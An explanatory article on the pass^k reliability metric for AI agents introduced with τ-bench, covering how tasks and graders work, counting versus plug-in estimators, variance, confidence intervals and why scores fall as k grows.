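# Pass^k: Scoring AI Agents on Whether Every Repeated Run Succeeds

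## Agents, repeated runs and the benchmark that introduced pass^k

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures how reliably an AI agent can do the same task repeatedly. It is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. When k is 1, this is the ordinary success rate. When k is 8, one failed attempt makes the whole set of eight a failure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed the measure in *τ-bench* (June 2024), along with a benchmark of the same name that they built at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents to other businesses.

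### Agents, tasks and runs

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works through a job in several steps instead of answering once. Software around the model gives it instructions, carries out the tool calls it produces (such as a database lookup or a computer command) and feeds the results back so the model can choose its next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build agent evaluations, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and this software together.

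A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks. Each task consists of a starting state, a request and a rule for deciding success. A run, sometimes called a trial, attempt or sample, is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start. The grader is the procedure that determines whether the run succeeded, and a good one does not rely on the agent's claims. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends a conversation by saying that the flight is booked, but the run succeeds only if a reservation exists in the database.

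The single-run success rate is the fraction of tasks an agent completes when it tries each task once. Papers write it as pass@1 or pass^1, which are the same number. It is the figure on most leaderboards, and readers would need little else if an agent did the same thing every time.

An AI agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task. The language model behind it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. The programs that serve large models round their arithmetic, split it across processors and batch requests together in ways that vary over time, and the tiny numerical differences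 that result can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

A different word may be harmless in a one-paragraph answer, but early in an agent's run it can change everything that follows. The model conditions each new token on everything before it, including the results of its own tool calls, so the difference can alter which tool it calls and what comes back. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems and found that pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the run.

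In one of their pairs, a small difference in wording led to different outcomes. The task was to add a method to a component of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Two runs of the same model at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Neither phrase suggested which run would fail. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and inserted the new method where it broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

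Flips like this are common enough to matter. *WatchPoint*, a 2026 study of agents that build web applications, compared two configurations that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have matched exactly. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still switched between pass and fail. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which gives partial credit, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. That example is hand-picked, so the *WatchPoint* count is a better guide to how often results change. According to *SaaS-Bench*, a task with more decision points offers more places for two runs to separate early and end far apart, which fits the Django case well.

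### How τ-bench works

τ-bench (the name abbreviates "Tool-Agent-User") adds one more moving part, a customer who talks back. Earlier agent benchmarks mostly gave the agent all the information at the start and left it alone. Here the agent has to extract what it needs through conversation, as a person on a helpdesk would.

The benchmark has two fictional domains modelled on real businesses. In the conference version of the paper (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the retail domain has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its customers want to cancel or modify a pending order, return or exchange a delivered one, correct an address, or get information. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 American cities. Its customers want to book, change or cancel a flight, or get a refund.

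The agent cannot see the database directly. It works through tools, which are functions that it calls by name with arguments. Some tools only read, such as one that looks up a customer's reservation. Others write to the database, for example to cancel a booking or return items. The retail domain has seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not change it. The airline domain has six that write and seven that do not.

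The agent also receives a written policy with the shop's or airline's rules. The tools enforce some of these rules, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that the customer doesn't have, but they don't check many others. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin class, yet the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Rules can also interact. The airline forbids changes to a basic economy ticket but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so if a customer wants to change a ticket bought yesterday afternoon, the right response may be to refuse, then offer to cancel it and book another.

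A second language model, GPT-4 in the original set-up, plays the customer. It follows a private instruction describing who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. It sees the conversation so far but none of the agent's tool calls, and it writes new messages in every run. Sierra's *τ-Bench*, the company's launch announcement, presents this as a convenience because running a task again gives the same request in different words. The run ends when the simulated customer signals that it has finished, and the agent may take at most 30 actions.

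Then the grader checks that the final database is identical to the one the task's author specified and that the agent's messages contain all the facts the customer needed. A run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise, even if it completed most of the task.

### Mei Davis returns a water bottle

All of this depends on every task having exactly one correct outcome, however the conversation goes. One retail task shows how Yao and colleagues ensured this.

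The simulated customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each. The model playing her must raise both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The model's instruction also gives her some character: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

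The store allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei cannot have both. The agent has to look up the order, find the cheapest pet bed and the cheapest office chair in stock, calculate what the exchange would save ($41.64), compare that with the refund on the bottle ($54.04), tell her both figures and carry out the return.

Mei may word her opening message differently from run to run. The agent may look up the bottle first or the chair first, check something twice, or take four messages to explain what it explains in one on another run. None of that affects the grade, because reading leaves the database unchanged. To succeed, the agent must make exactly one write action, a return of that bottle from that order, refunded to the credit card on file. Its messages to Mei must also include the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

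A run can fail in several ways. If the agent processes the exchange first, it uses up the one action permitted on the order and can't correct the database afterwards. If it returns the bottle without mentioning the $41.64, it fails the second check. If it miscalculates and reports that the exchange saves more, Mei will choose the exchange, and the run will end with the wrong result.

Yao and colleagues had to word each instruction so that it allowed only one correct final database. If an instruction didn't say which card the customer preferred, for example, the simulated customer might pick one card in one run and another in the next, and two good conversations would leave two different databases. To prevent this, the team wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, tightened the wording and repeated. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with gpt-4-turbo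 and reviewed the ones it rarely or never solved. Some faults remained, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* now lists grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

Even when a task has no errors, "success" has a rather narrow meaning. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking Mei to confirm has broken the store's policy, yet it passes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can also fail after serving the customer well. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the task's author had foreseen.

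### Why an average was not enough

Yao and colleagues start from what a business needs before it deploys an agent to customers. The agent must talk to people and use tools over a long exchange, follow the rules, and keep doing so "at scale, across millions of interactions". A single-run average is a poor measure of this last requirement. Many of an airline's customers will bring it the same problem, phrased a little differently, and the airline wants all of them to get the correct answer. In its launch announcement, Sierra complained that existing benchmarks reported average performance and did not measure reliability.

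Researchers who test code-writing models already had a well-known metric for repeated runs, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, whereas pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k is reasonable for code because a programmer can generate ten solutions, run the tests on each and keep the one that works, and the nine failures waste only computing time. A helpdesk cannot serve a customer ten times and keep the best conversation, and by the time someone notices a wrong cancellation, the seat may have gone to someone else. Similarly, Yao and colleagues explain that they left out agent designs that learn from a failed first try because a real agent gets one chance with each customer.

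Pass^k requires success in all k runs. The request, the starting database and the rules are the same in every run, so any difference in outcome must come from the words the two language models generate during the conversation. An agent with a high pass^k succeeds consistently despite this variation.

### The first results

OpenAI's gpt-4o performed best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024. It succeeded in 61.2% of single runs in the retail domain and 35.2% in the airline domain. Anthropic's claude-3-opus was close behind in airline (34.7%) but far behind in retail (44.2%), and gpt-3.5-turbo succeeded in only 20.0% of retail runs and 10.8% of airline runs.

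When all eight runs of a retail task had to succeed, gpt-4o's score fell from above 60% to below 25%. Sierra told its business readers this meant the agent had only a one-in-four chance of resolving eight cases of the same issue with different customers. That figure is an average over tasks of very different difficulty, so it isn't the chance for any particular issue. Still, the size of the drop was the paper's main finding and the reason others adopted the metric. According to Sierra, leading models now routinely exceed 80% on single runs in the retail and airline domains and in a telecom domain added later.

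To find out why runs failed, Yao and colleagues read one gpt-4o run of each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty of these runs had failed. Four failures came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which the researchers then fixed, and the other 36 were the agent's mistakes.

| What went wrong | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right kind of tool call with a wrong detail, or wrong or missing information for the customer | 20 | A customer wants a dimmer lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent picks the wrong one from the stock |
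| Wrong decision under the store's rules | 9 | A customer wants to exchange two items; the agent exchanges one and thereby uses up the only exchange allowed |
| Only part of the request resolved | 7 | A customer wants a wrong address corrected on every order; the agent stops after checking one |

So in more than half of the failures, the agent had broadly the right idea but made a mistake in looking up information or passing it on. Breaches of the rules were rarer in retail, perhaps because the retail rules are close to common sense. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from gpt-4o's instructions, its retail score dropped only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but its score in the airline domain, where the rules are more detailed, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The breakdown doesn't show which of the 36 failures would happen again, because it covers only one run per task. Only repeated runs can distinguish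 a request that gpt-4o always gets wrong from one that it gets wrong one time in five.

Yao and colleagues put the cost of running every retail task once at about $200, with gpt-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the simulated customer. But their itemised prices, $0.38 per task for the agent and $0.23 for the customer, come to about $70 for the 115 tasks. The $200 figure is roughly what three runs of each task would cost, and three was the minimum they used for their main results. At the itemised prices, eight runs of every retail task would have cost about $560 for a single agent. Input text made up 95.9% of the agent's cost, mainly because the model has to process the long policy and tool descriptions again at every step.

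## How pass^k is defined and calculated

For a given agent, every task in a benchmark has a true success rate, θ (theta), which is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent could repeat the task forever. The same agent might have a θ of 0.9 on Mei Davis's water bottle task and 0.2 on a more complicated exchange. Evaluators can't observe θ directly, so they have to estimate it from a handful of runs, and this accounts for nearly all the difficulty of calculating pass^k.

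### The definitions

If the runs of a task are independent, the chance that k of them all succeed is θ multiplied by itself k times, or θ^k. Pass^k is the average of this quantity over the tasks:

pass^k = average over tasks of θ^k

The chance that all k runs fail is (1 − θ)^k, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − θ)^k

With k = 8, the agent has a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the task with θ = 0.9 and is practically certain to succeed at least once. On the task with θ = 0.2, succeeding in all eight runs is almost impossible, but the chance of at least one success is 83%. If these two tasks were the whole benchmark, the agent's single-run success rate would be 55%, its pass^8 about 22% and its pass@8 about 92%.

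pass^k is always at most pass^1, which is at most pass@k. On a single task, multiplying probabilities can't increase them, so θ^k is never above θ. Likewise, (1 − θ)^k is never above the failure rate 1 − θ, so 1 − (1 − θ)^k is never below θ. Averaging over tasks preserves this order. When k is above 1, the three scores are equal only if the agent always or never succeeds on each task, so any gap comes from tasks that it sometimes solves. For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, the gap between pass@k and pass^k reached 24.9 percentage points.

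*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits pass@k to a 2019 paper by Kulal and others on turning pseudocode into programs. The 2021 paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python, and a test set of 164 hand-written programming problems, each with unit tests (small programs that check whether the code gives the right outputs). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% when only one of 100 attempts had to pass.

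That second figure depends on having tests to identify an attempt that works. A further-trained version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, the share fell to 44.5%, so most of the gain from repeated attempts disappeared without the tests. They also found that the best temperature for one smaller model was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which improves the odds that one of them works.

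### Counting groups of runs

The most direct way to measure pass^k is to run every task exactly k times and count the tasks with k successes. This gives the right answer on average, but it discards information. When k is eight, for example, a task with seven successes counts the same as a task with none. Kulal and colleagues had measured pass@k from exactly k runs per task, and Chen and colleagues objected that the results varied too much. They instead ran each task more than k times (200 times, for values of k up to 100) and used every possible group of k runs. Yao and colleagues applied the same method to pass^k.

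Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. Pick any k of the n runs. If the evaluator had stopped after just those k, the task would have scored 1 if they were all successes and 0 otherwise. No group of k has a better claim to be the real experiment than any other, so the sensible thing is to average over all of them. The number of ways to choose k runs from n is C(n,k), read "n choose k", and the number of groups that contain only successes is C(c,k). The estimate for the task is therefore

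C(c,k) / C(n,k)

with a value of zero if there are fewer than k successes. The score for the benchmark is the average of these estimates over tasks. For pass@k, the same argument applied to failures gives 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times, the estimates would average out to θ^k for any value of θ. Each group consists of k different runs, so the chance that it contains only successes is θ^k. The estimator is an average of these all-or-nothing scores, each with expected value θ^k, so its own expected value is also θ^k. The groups overlap heavily, which affects the spread of the estimates but not their expected value.

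If an agent attempts three tasks four times each and succeeds 4, 3 and 1 times, its single-run success rate is the average of 100%, 75% and 25%, or 66.7%.

For k = 2, the four runs form six possible pairs. On the task with four successes, both runs succeed in all six pairs. On the task with three successes, suppose the fourth run failed. Three of the six pairs exclude that run (1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3), so three count. The task with one success has no successful pair. The score is the average of 6/6, 3/6 and 0/6, which is 50%. For k = 3, there are four possible trios, and the shares are 4/4, 1/4 and 0/4, which average 41.7%. For k = 4, the only group is all four runs, and only the task with four successes passes, so the score is 33.3%.

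| k | pass^k by counting | Average of (c/n)^k over tasks | Overall average raised to the power k | pass@k by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 54.2% | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 47.9% | 29.6% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 44.0% | 19.8% | 100% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) limits both counting formulas to cases where k is no larger than n and every run starts from a reset environment, so that earlier runs don't affect later ones. If a second run of Mei's task began with the bottle already returned, it would be a different task, and grouping it with the first would be meaningless.

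### The power of an average

The fourth column of the table shows the result of a common mistake, raising the overall success rate (66.7%) to the power k. At k = 4 this gives 19.8%, well below the 33.3% from counting.

Averaging the success rates before raising them to the power k gives the wrong result because it treats all three tasks as equally hard. The agent never failed the first task, so that task alone contributes 33.3 points to pass^4, but averaging first reduces its contribution because of failures on the other two. In general, the average of θ^k is at least as large as the average θ raised to the power k, and the two are equal only if every task has the same θ or k is 1. The shortcut therefore underestimates reliability when θ varies between tasks and k is greater than 1, and the error is largest for an agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others.

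The mistake is easy to make, partly because popular explanations encourage it. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a blog post for developers, defines pass^k as (c/n)^k and calculates that a flight-rebooking agent that gets 70% of requests right has a 34.3% chance of handling three in a row. That is correct if every request has the same 70% chance of success. But if the 70% is an average, and the agent always succeeds on seven kinds of request in ten and always fails on the other three, its pass^3 is 70%.

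For that second agent, 34.3% is the chance that three customers all leave satisfied when their problems are drawn independently at random from the mix (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Pass^k is the chance that k customers with the *same* problem all leave satisfied, averaged over problems. A business may care about both numbers, but an evaluator who publishes one under the other's name gives readers the wrong figure.

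### The plug-in estimator

Working task by task avoids that mistake but leaves a choice of formula. The obvious one, called a plug-in estimator, substitutes each task's observed success rate, c/n, for θ and raises it to the power k. The table's third column shows its results, which are higher than the counting formula's for every k above 1.

This bias extends beyond the example. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, attribute it to drawing runs with replacement. The value (c/n)^k is the chance of getting k successes when each run is put back before the next draw. On the task with three successes in four runs, the plug-in gives a pass^4 of 31.6%, although the only group of four runs contains a failure. The 31.6% comes from draws that use some successful run more than once, as if the agent had succeeded again.

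The bias also follows from the shape of θ^k, which curves upward. With few runs, c/n will sometimes be above θ and sometimes below. Overshooting raises the k-th power by more than undershooting by the same amount lowers it, so (c/n)^k is too high on average.

Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 80% and an evaluator runs it ten times to estimate pass^8. The true value of pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

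| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result if θ = 0.8 | Counting estimate of θ^8 | Plug-in estimate of θ^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over many evaluations | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

With exactly eight successes, the plug-in estimate equals the true value, while the counting formula gives 2.2%, which looks far too low. Over many evaluations, however, the counting estimates average 16.8%, the true value, while the plug-in estimates average 28.7%, about 12 points too high.

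The table also shows that the counting formula gives coarse scores when k is close to n. With ten runs and k = 8, it can produce only four values: 0%, 2.2%, 20% and 100%. Only 20% is close to 16.8%. Any group of eight runs leaves out only two, so if the agent fails three times, every group includes a failure. If it fails twice, exactly one of the 45 groups contains no failures. At k = n, a task can score only 0% or 100%.

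On a benchmark with many tasks, lumpiness matters less than bias. Some tasks' estimates will be above their true values and others below, so these errors tend to cancel in the average. The plug-in's bias is in the same direction on every task, so averaging doesn't remove it. The bias does shrink with more runs. In the blog post's example of 70 successes in 100 runs with k = 3, the plug-in gives 34.3% and counting gives 33.9%, a negligible difference. For n = 10 and k = 8, the difference is too large to ignore. Because the bias depends on n, two laboratories that ran the same agent 10 and 50 times would report systematically different plug-in scores.

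### Eight successes out of ten

In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) present a framework that tests agents against simulated users with different personalities, and they calculate pass^k with the counting formula. They warn developers that an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs "sounds production-ready" but has a pass^8 of 2.2%, which they interpret as the chance that the agent will serve eight consecutive users well.

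The 2.2% is calculated correctly but misinterpreted. It is one of the four values that the formula can return for ten runs. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, as the passage implies, the chance that it serves eight users in a row well is 16.8%. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for eight successes in ten (by the Clopper–Pearson method, which keeps every success rate that the observed count does not rule out) runs from about 44% to 97%. Raising both ends to the eighth power gives an interval for θ^8 from 0.2% to 82%, so the chance of eight good experiences in a row could be almost anything short of near-certainty.

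A later experiment in the same paper has a milder version of this problem. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of task and personality. On a task about refund eligibility, its single-run success rate was between 0.88 and 0.94 depending on the personality, while its pass^8 was between 0.23 and 0.50. The drop from the single-run rates is real and worth reporting. But 0.88 is 14 successes out of 16 and 0.94 is 15 out of 16, so the difference between a pass^8 of 0.23 and one of 0.50 comes from a single run. That is too little evidence to conclude that the agent serves one personality twice as reliably as another. Agarwal and colleagues are more careful elsewhere. When three of eight runs succeed from a certain point in that task, they give a 95% interval of 14% to 69% for the success rate and ask readers to wait for more runs.

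### Overlapping groups

Milletarì and Kundu derive a formula for how much the counting estimate for one task varies from one evaluation to the next. Their derivation starts from the overlap between groups.

Take two groups of k runs from the same n, and suppose that they have r runs in common. Between them they contain 2k − r different runs, so the chance that both groups are all successes is θ^(2k−r). If the groups had no runs in common, it would be θ^(2k). The difference between these two is the covariance of the groups, which measures how far they succeed and fail together. Weight it by the chance P(r) that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r runs, add up over r, and the result is the variance of the estimate:

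variance = sum over r from 1 to k of P(r) × [θ^(2k−r) − θ^(2k)]

where P(r) = C(k,r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n,k)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. For an unbiased estimator, it is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. With ten runs and k = 8, any two groups share at least six runs, so the 45 groups carry little more information than one group. For θ = 0.8, the formula gives a standard error of 30 percentage points around a true value of 16.8%. With eight runs, the standard error would be 37 points. With twenty, it falls to about 18 because most pairs of groups share only two to four runs.

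Even an error of 18 points is too large to measure a single task reliably, so pass^k is used for benchmarks, where it is averaged over many tasks. Averaging divides the error by the square root of the number of tasks. Over 50 tasks like this one, the size of τ-bench's airline domain, the 30-point error for ten runs shrinks to about 4 points.

Since θ is unknown, evaluators have to substitute the observed c/n into the formula. This works tolerably in the middle of the range but fails at the ends. If all n runs succeed, the substituted value is 1, so every term of the sum is zero and so is the standard error. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the true success rate may still be below 100%, just as a task with no successes may still be possible. An agent with perfect records on many tasks will therefore have error bars that are too short. Classical results on this type of estimator already included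 the general variance formula, and two other manuscripts from 2026 discuss it for pass^k. The Microsoft paper mainly adds a way to combine the uncertainties of single tasks into an uncertainty for the whole benchmark.

### More runs or more tasks

At that level, the right error bar depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If it describes the agent's performance on exactly these tasks, more runs can make the error as small as anyone likes. But if the benchmark is treated as a sample of a broader kind of task, some uncertainty remains no matter how many times the agent attempts the same tasks, because a different sample might have been easier or harder.

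Milletarì and Kundu show the size of this effect with simulated data. They drew success rates for 20 tasks at random between 0 and 1 and generated 100 runs of each task. The first 20 runs of every task make 400 results, with an average success rate of 48.25%. Treating these results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025. Accounting for which results came from the same task nearly triples it, to 0.073. This widens the rough 95% interval for the average from 43%–53% to 34%–63%.

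The variance of the average has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance of θ between tasks + average run-to-run variance of c/n) / number of tasks

Adding runs reduces only the run-to-run part of the variance. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even an unlimited number of runs of 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 0.065. The figure of 0.025 would be correct for 400 different tasks, each run once. This example uses the single-run average, but the same reasoning applies to pass^k, with the variation of θ^k between tasks replacing the variation of θ.

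That seems to favor spreading the runs over as many tasks as possible, though the counting formula for pass^k needs at least k runs of each task. With 400 runs and k = 8, the limit is 50 tasks. An evaluator who wants pass^8 for a population of tasks would do well to use close to the maximum number of tasks, accept coarse estimates for single tasks, and rely on the average.

The formula assumes that the benchmark's tasks are independent draws from a larger population, which is seldom strictly true. Yao and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and more runs can't correct for an unrepresentative selection of tasks. Adding tasks doesn't always help either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of agent leaderboards, concludes that additional evaluation is useful only when it addresses the source of uncertainty that matters for the claim. For example, choosing between two agents for the exact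 tasks in the benchmark requires more runs, while showing that one *model* is better regardless of the software around it may require testing with other software.

Milletarì and Kundu also applied the framework to real agents. They compared a Qwen model's results on about 500 business tasks in five domains before and after further training by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to success more likely. The single-run rate rose in every domain, most of all in banking support, from 47.9% to 62.4%. The 95% intervals for the change in pass@5 and in pass@20 both included zero, but pass^k improved more noticeably. Training had apparently made the model more consistent on tasks that it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones. Of the 104 banking tasks, 69 had a higher observed success rate after training, but 28 had a lower one and 7 did not change.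 Only 46 of the changes were large enough for an approximate 95% interval to exclude zero.

### What a perfect record proves

The usual standard error is zero when every run succeeds, so a perfect record needs a different calculation. If the true success rate is θ, the chance of n successes in n runs is θ^n. This chance is 5% when θ = 0.05^(1/n) and smaller for any lower θ, so 0.05^(1/n) is the one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate.

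For 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower limit on the success rate is about 86%, so an agent that fails one run in eight (a success rate of 87.5%) could produce this record without extraordinary luck. The lower limit for pass^8 on that task is 0.86^8, or about 30%. For eight successes in eight runs, the lower limits are about 69% for the success rate and 5% for θ^8, although the counting formula gives a pass^8 of 100%.

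Strong claims about a single task therefore take a lot of runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's θ^8 on one task is at least 90%, an evaluator would need 228 successes and no failures. At τ-bench's itemised prices from 2024, those runs would cost about $139 for one retail task. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies for simulated robots, uses a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, which takes 45 runs if none fail. One failure raises the required number of runs to 77, two raise it to 105, and ten raise it to 306.

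Pooling different tasks makes the numbers look far better but changes what they measure. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports on software that turns written requirements into formal engineering models. All 604 combinations of prompt and language model that the study tried ended in a valid result, and the formula above gives a lower limit of 99.51% for the success rate. As the paper acknowledges, this limit applies to the average over that mixture of cases. A particular prompt could still fail half the time, provided that such prompts are rare. The 604 single successes therefore support a high pass^1. They also support a high pass^8 for the task population, since an average θ of 99.51% implies a pass^8 of at least 96%, but they give no assurance about any one task.

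### Intervals from few runs

Most agent evaluations have neither hundreds of runs per task nor hundreds of tasks, so several groups have looked for ways to calculate intervals from small samples. The simplest is the bootstrap, which draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as before, then recalculates the score and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated scores serves as the interval. Each draw should take a whole task with all its runs, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does for the single-run rates in its benchmark of business workflows. Redrawing individual runs would repeat the mistake of counting 400 results as 400 tasks.

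Another approach, Bayesian estimation, starts with an assumption about which success rates are plausible (the prior) and updates it with the observed runs. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a replacement for pass@k, which it found gives unstable rankings when there are few runs. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, eight successes in ten runs give an expected θ^8 of 17%, a more sensible figure for one task than 2.2%. But a different prior would give a different figure. The function list for the paper's software package includes a credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for pass@k, but only a single number for pass^k.

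The most developed proposal for pass^k estimates the prior from the data. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) assumes that the success rates of a benchmark's tasks follow a beta distribution, which is smooth and can take many shapes, or a mixture of up to four beta distributions. The method chooses the distribution that best fits all the observed counts together, then uses it to calculate pass^k for any k, including k larger than n, with a confidence interval and without running the model again.

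They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded runs per task. They made estimates from only a few of the runs and compared each with the counting formula's result for all 80. With ten runs per task and k = 60, the plug-in estimate of pass^60 was off by 12.0 points on average and the fitted distribution by 4.9. The plug-in estimate needed roughly 30 runs to match the fitted distribution's accuracy with ten. When k was no larger than the number of runs, however, counting was more accurate than the fitted distribution in every collection. They recommend counting when there are at least k runs, and using the fitted distribution for larger k and for intervals. This advice seems sound, although the comparison slightly favours counting because counting also produced the reference values.

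On a mathematics competition with 30 problems and five runs of each, the 95% intervals for pass^60 were about 30 points wide. For all 20 models, the interval contained the 80-run value. The test data were mathematics and science questions, with no tools or simulated customers, so the method's accuracy on agents is still unknown.

Any estimate for k above n also depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Suppose an evaluator runs every task once and half the runs succeed. Pass^2 is 25% if every task has a θ of 0.5, but 50% if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. A second run of each task would distinguish these cases, but pass^3 would still be ambiguous in the same way. With n runs per task, the results determine pass^1 to pass^n, and values for larger k are extrapolated along whatever curve the analyst has assumed. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k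 Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) likewise describes similar forecasts for pass@k as projections of a model, not estimates of something that the data alone determine.

### What to report

Readers can't tell most of these cases apart from a pass^k score alone. At a minimum, a report should give the number of runs per task (n) along with k, since a pass^8 estimated from eight runs is less reliable than one estimated from forty. It should also name the estimator, because the counting formula and the plug-in can differ by ten points or more on the same data. Finally, it should give an interval and explain how it was calculated and whether it covers only these tasks or others like them. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that public leaderboards often can't establish a winner between neighbouring ranks once uncertainty is included, and that the rules for handling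 repeated attempts can by themselves change the score.

The number of successes and runs for each task is the most useful thing to publish, and also the easiest. From "4 of 4, 3 of 4, 1 of 4", anyone can work out every figure in the three-task table above, choose a different k or estimator, and calculate a confidence interval that the original paper omitted.

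## Why the score falls as k grows

Every extra run is another chance to fail, so pass^k can only fall or stay level as k grows. How fast it falls depends on how the agent's failures are spread across tasks. Three hypothetical agents could each succeed in 60% of single runs but differ in where they fail. The even agent has a 60% chance of success on every task. The mixed agent has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. The all-or-nothing agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest.

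| k | Even agent | Mixed agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 33.2% | 60% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 21.5% | 60% |
| 16 | 0.03% | 9.3% | 60% |

These agents would tie on a leaderboard of single-run averages. Their decay curves (pass^k plotted against k) have almost nothing in common.

### An average of powers

Pass^k is the average of θ^k over tasks. Statisticians call the average k-th power of a quantity its k-th moment, and Tironi and colleagues write pass^k in this form. Higher moments depend more on the largest values, because raising success rates to a high power shrinks low ones far more than high ones. At k = 8, a success rate of 90% becomes 43%, while 30% becomes less than 0.01%, so practically all of the mixed agent's 21.5% comes from the half of the tasks it does better on.

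The decay curve therefore lists the moments of the distribution of θ. Its values at all k, with no upper limit on k, would determine the whole distribution. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) relies on a classical theorem that proves this for any quantity limited to the range from 0 to 1.

This distribution depends on both the agent and the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu compare a task to a school assignment, which has an intended level of difficulty but challenges each student differently. A stricter grader or a shorter time limit can also lower θ without any change to the model.

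Raising the overall average to the power k never overestimates pass^k, and the proof needs only a straight line. Let m be the average success rate, pass^1. Draw the curve x^k for x between 0 and 1, and then the straight line that touches the curve at x = m. The height of this line at any x is m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (x − m). Since the curve gets steeper as x increases, it climbs faster than the line to the right of m, and to the left of m it drops away more slowly. It never goes below the line, so for every task

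θ^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (θ − m)

Now average both sides over the tasks. The differences θ − m average to zero, because m is the average of θ, so the last term vanishes:

pass^k ≥ m^k = (pass^1)^k

For the mixed agent with k = 2, the line's height is 0.72 at θ = 0.9 and 0 at θ = 0.3, for an average of 0.36, the square of 0.6. The curve's heights at the same points are 0.81 and 0.09, for an average of 0.45.

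Since pass^k also can't exceed pass^1, an agent with a 60% average must have a pass^8 between 1.7% (the even agent) and 60% (the all-or-nothing agent).

### Testing equal difficulty on τ-bench

In τ-bench's retail domain, OpenAI's gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 1.9%, about two of the 115 tasks. Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%, more than ten times as much. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so gpt-4o's success rates must have differed a great deal between tasks.

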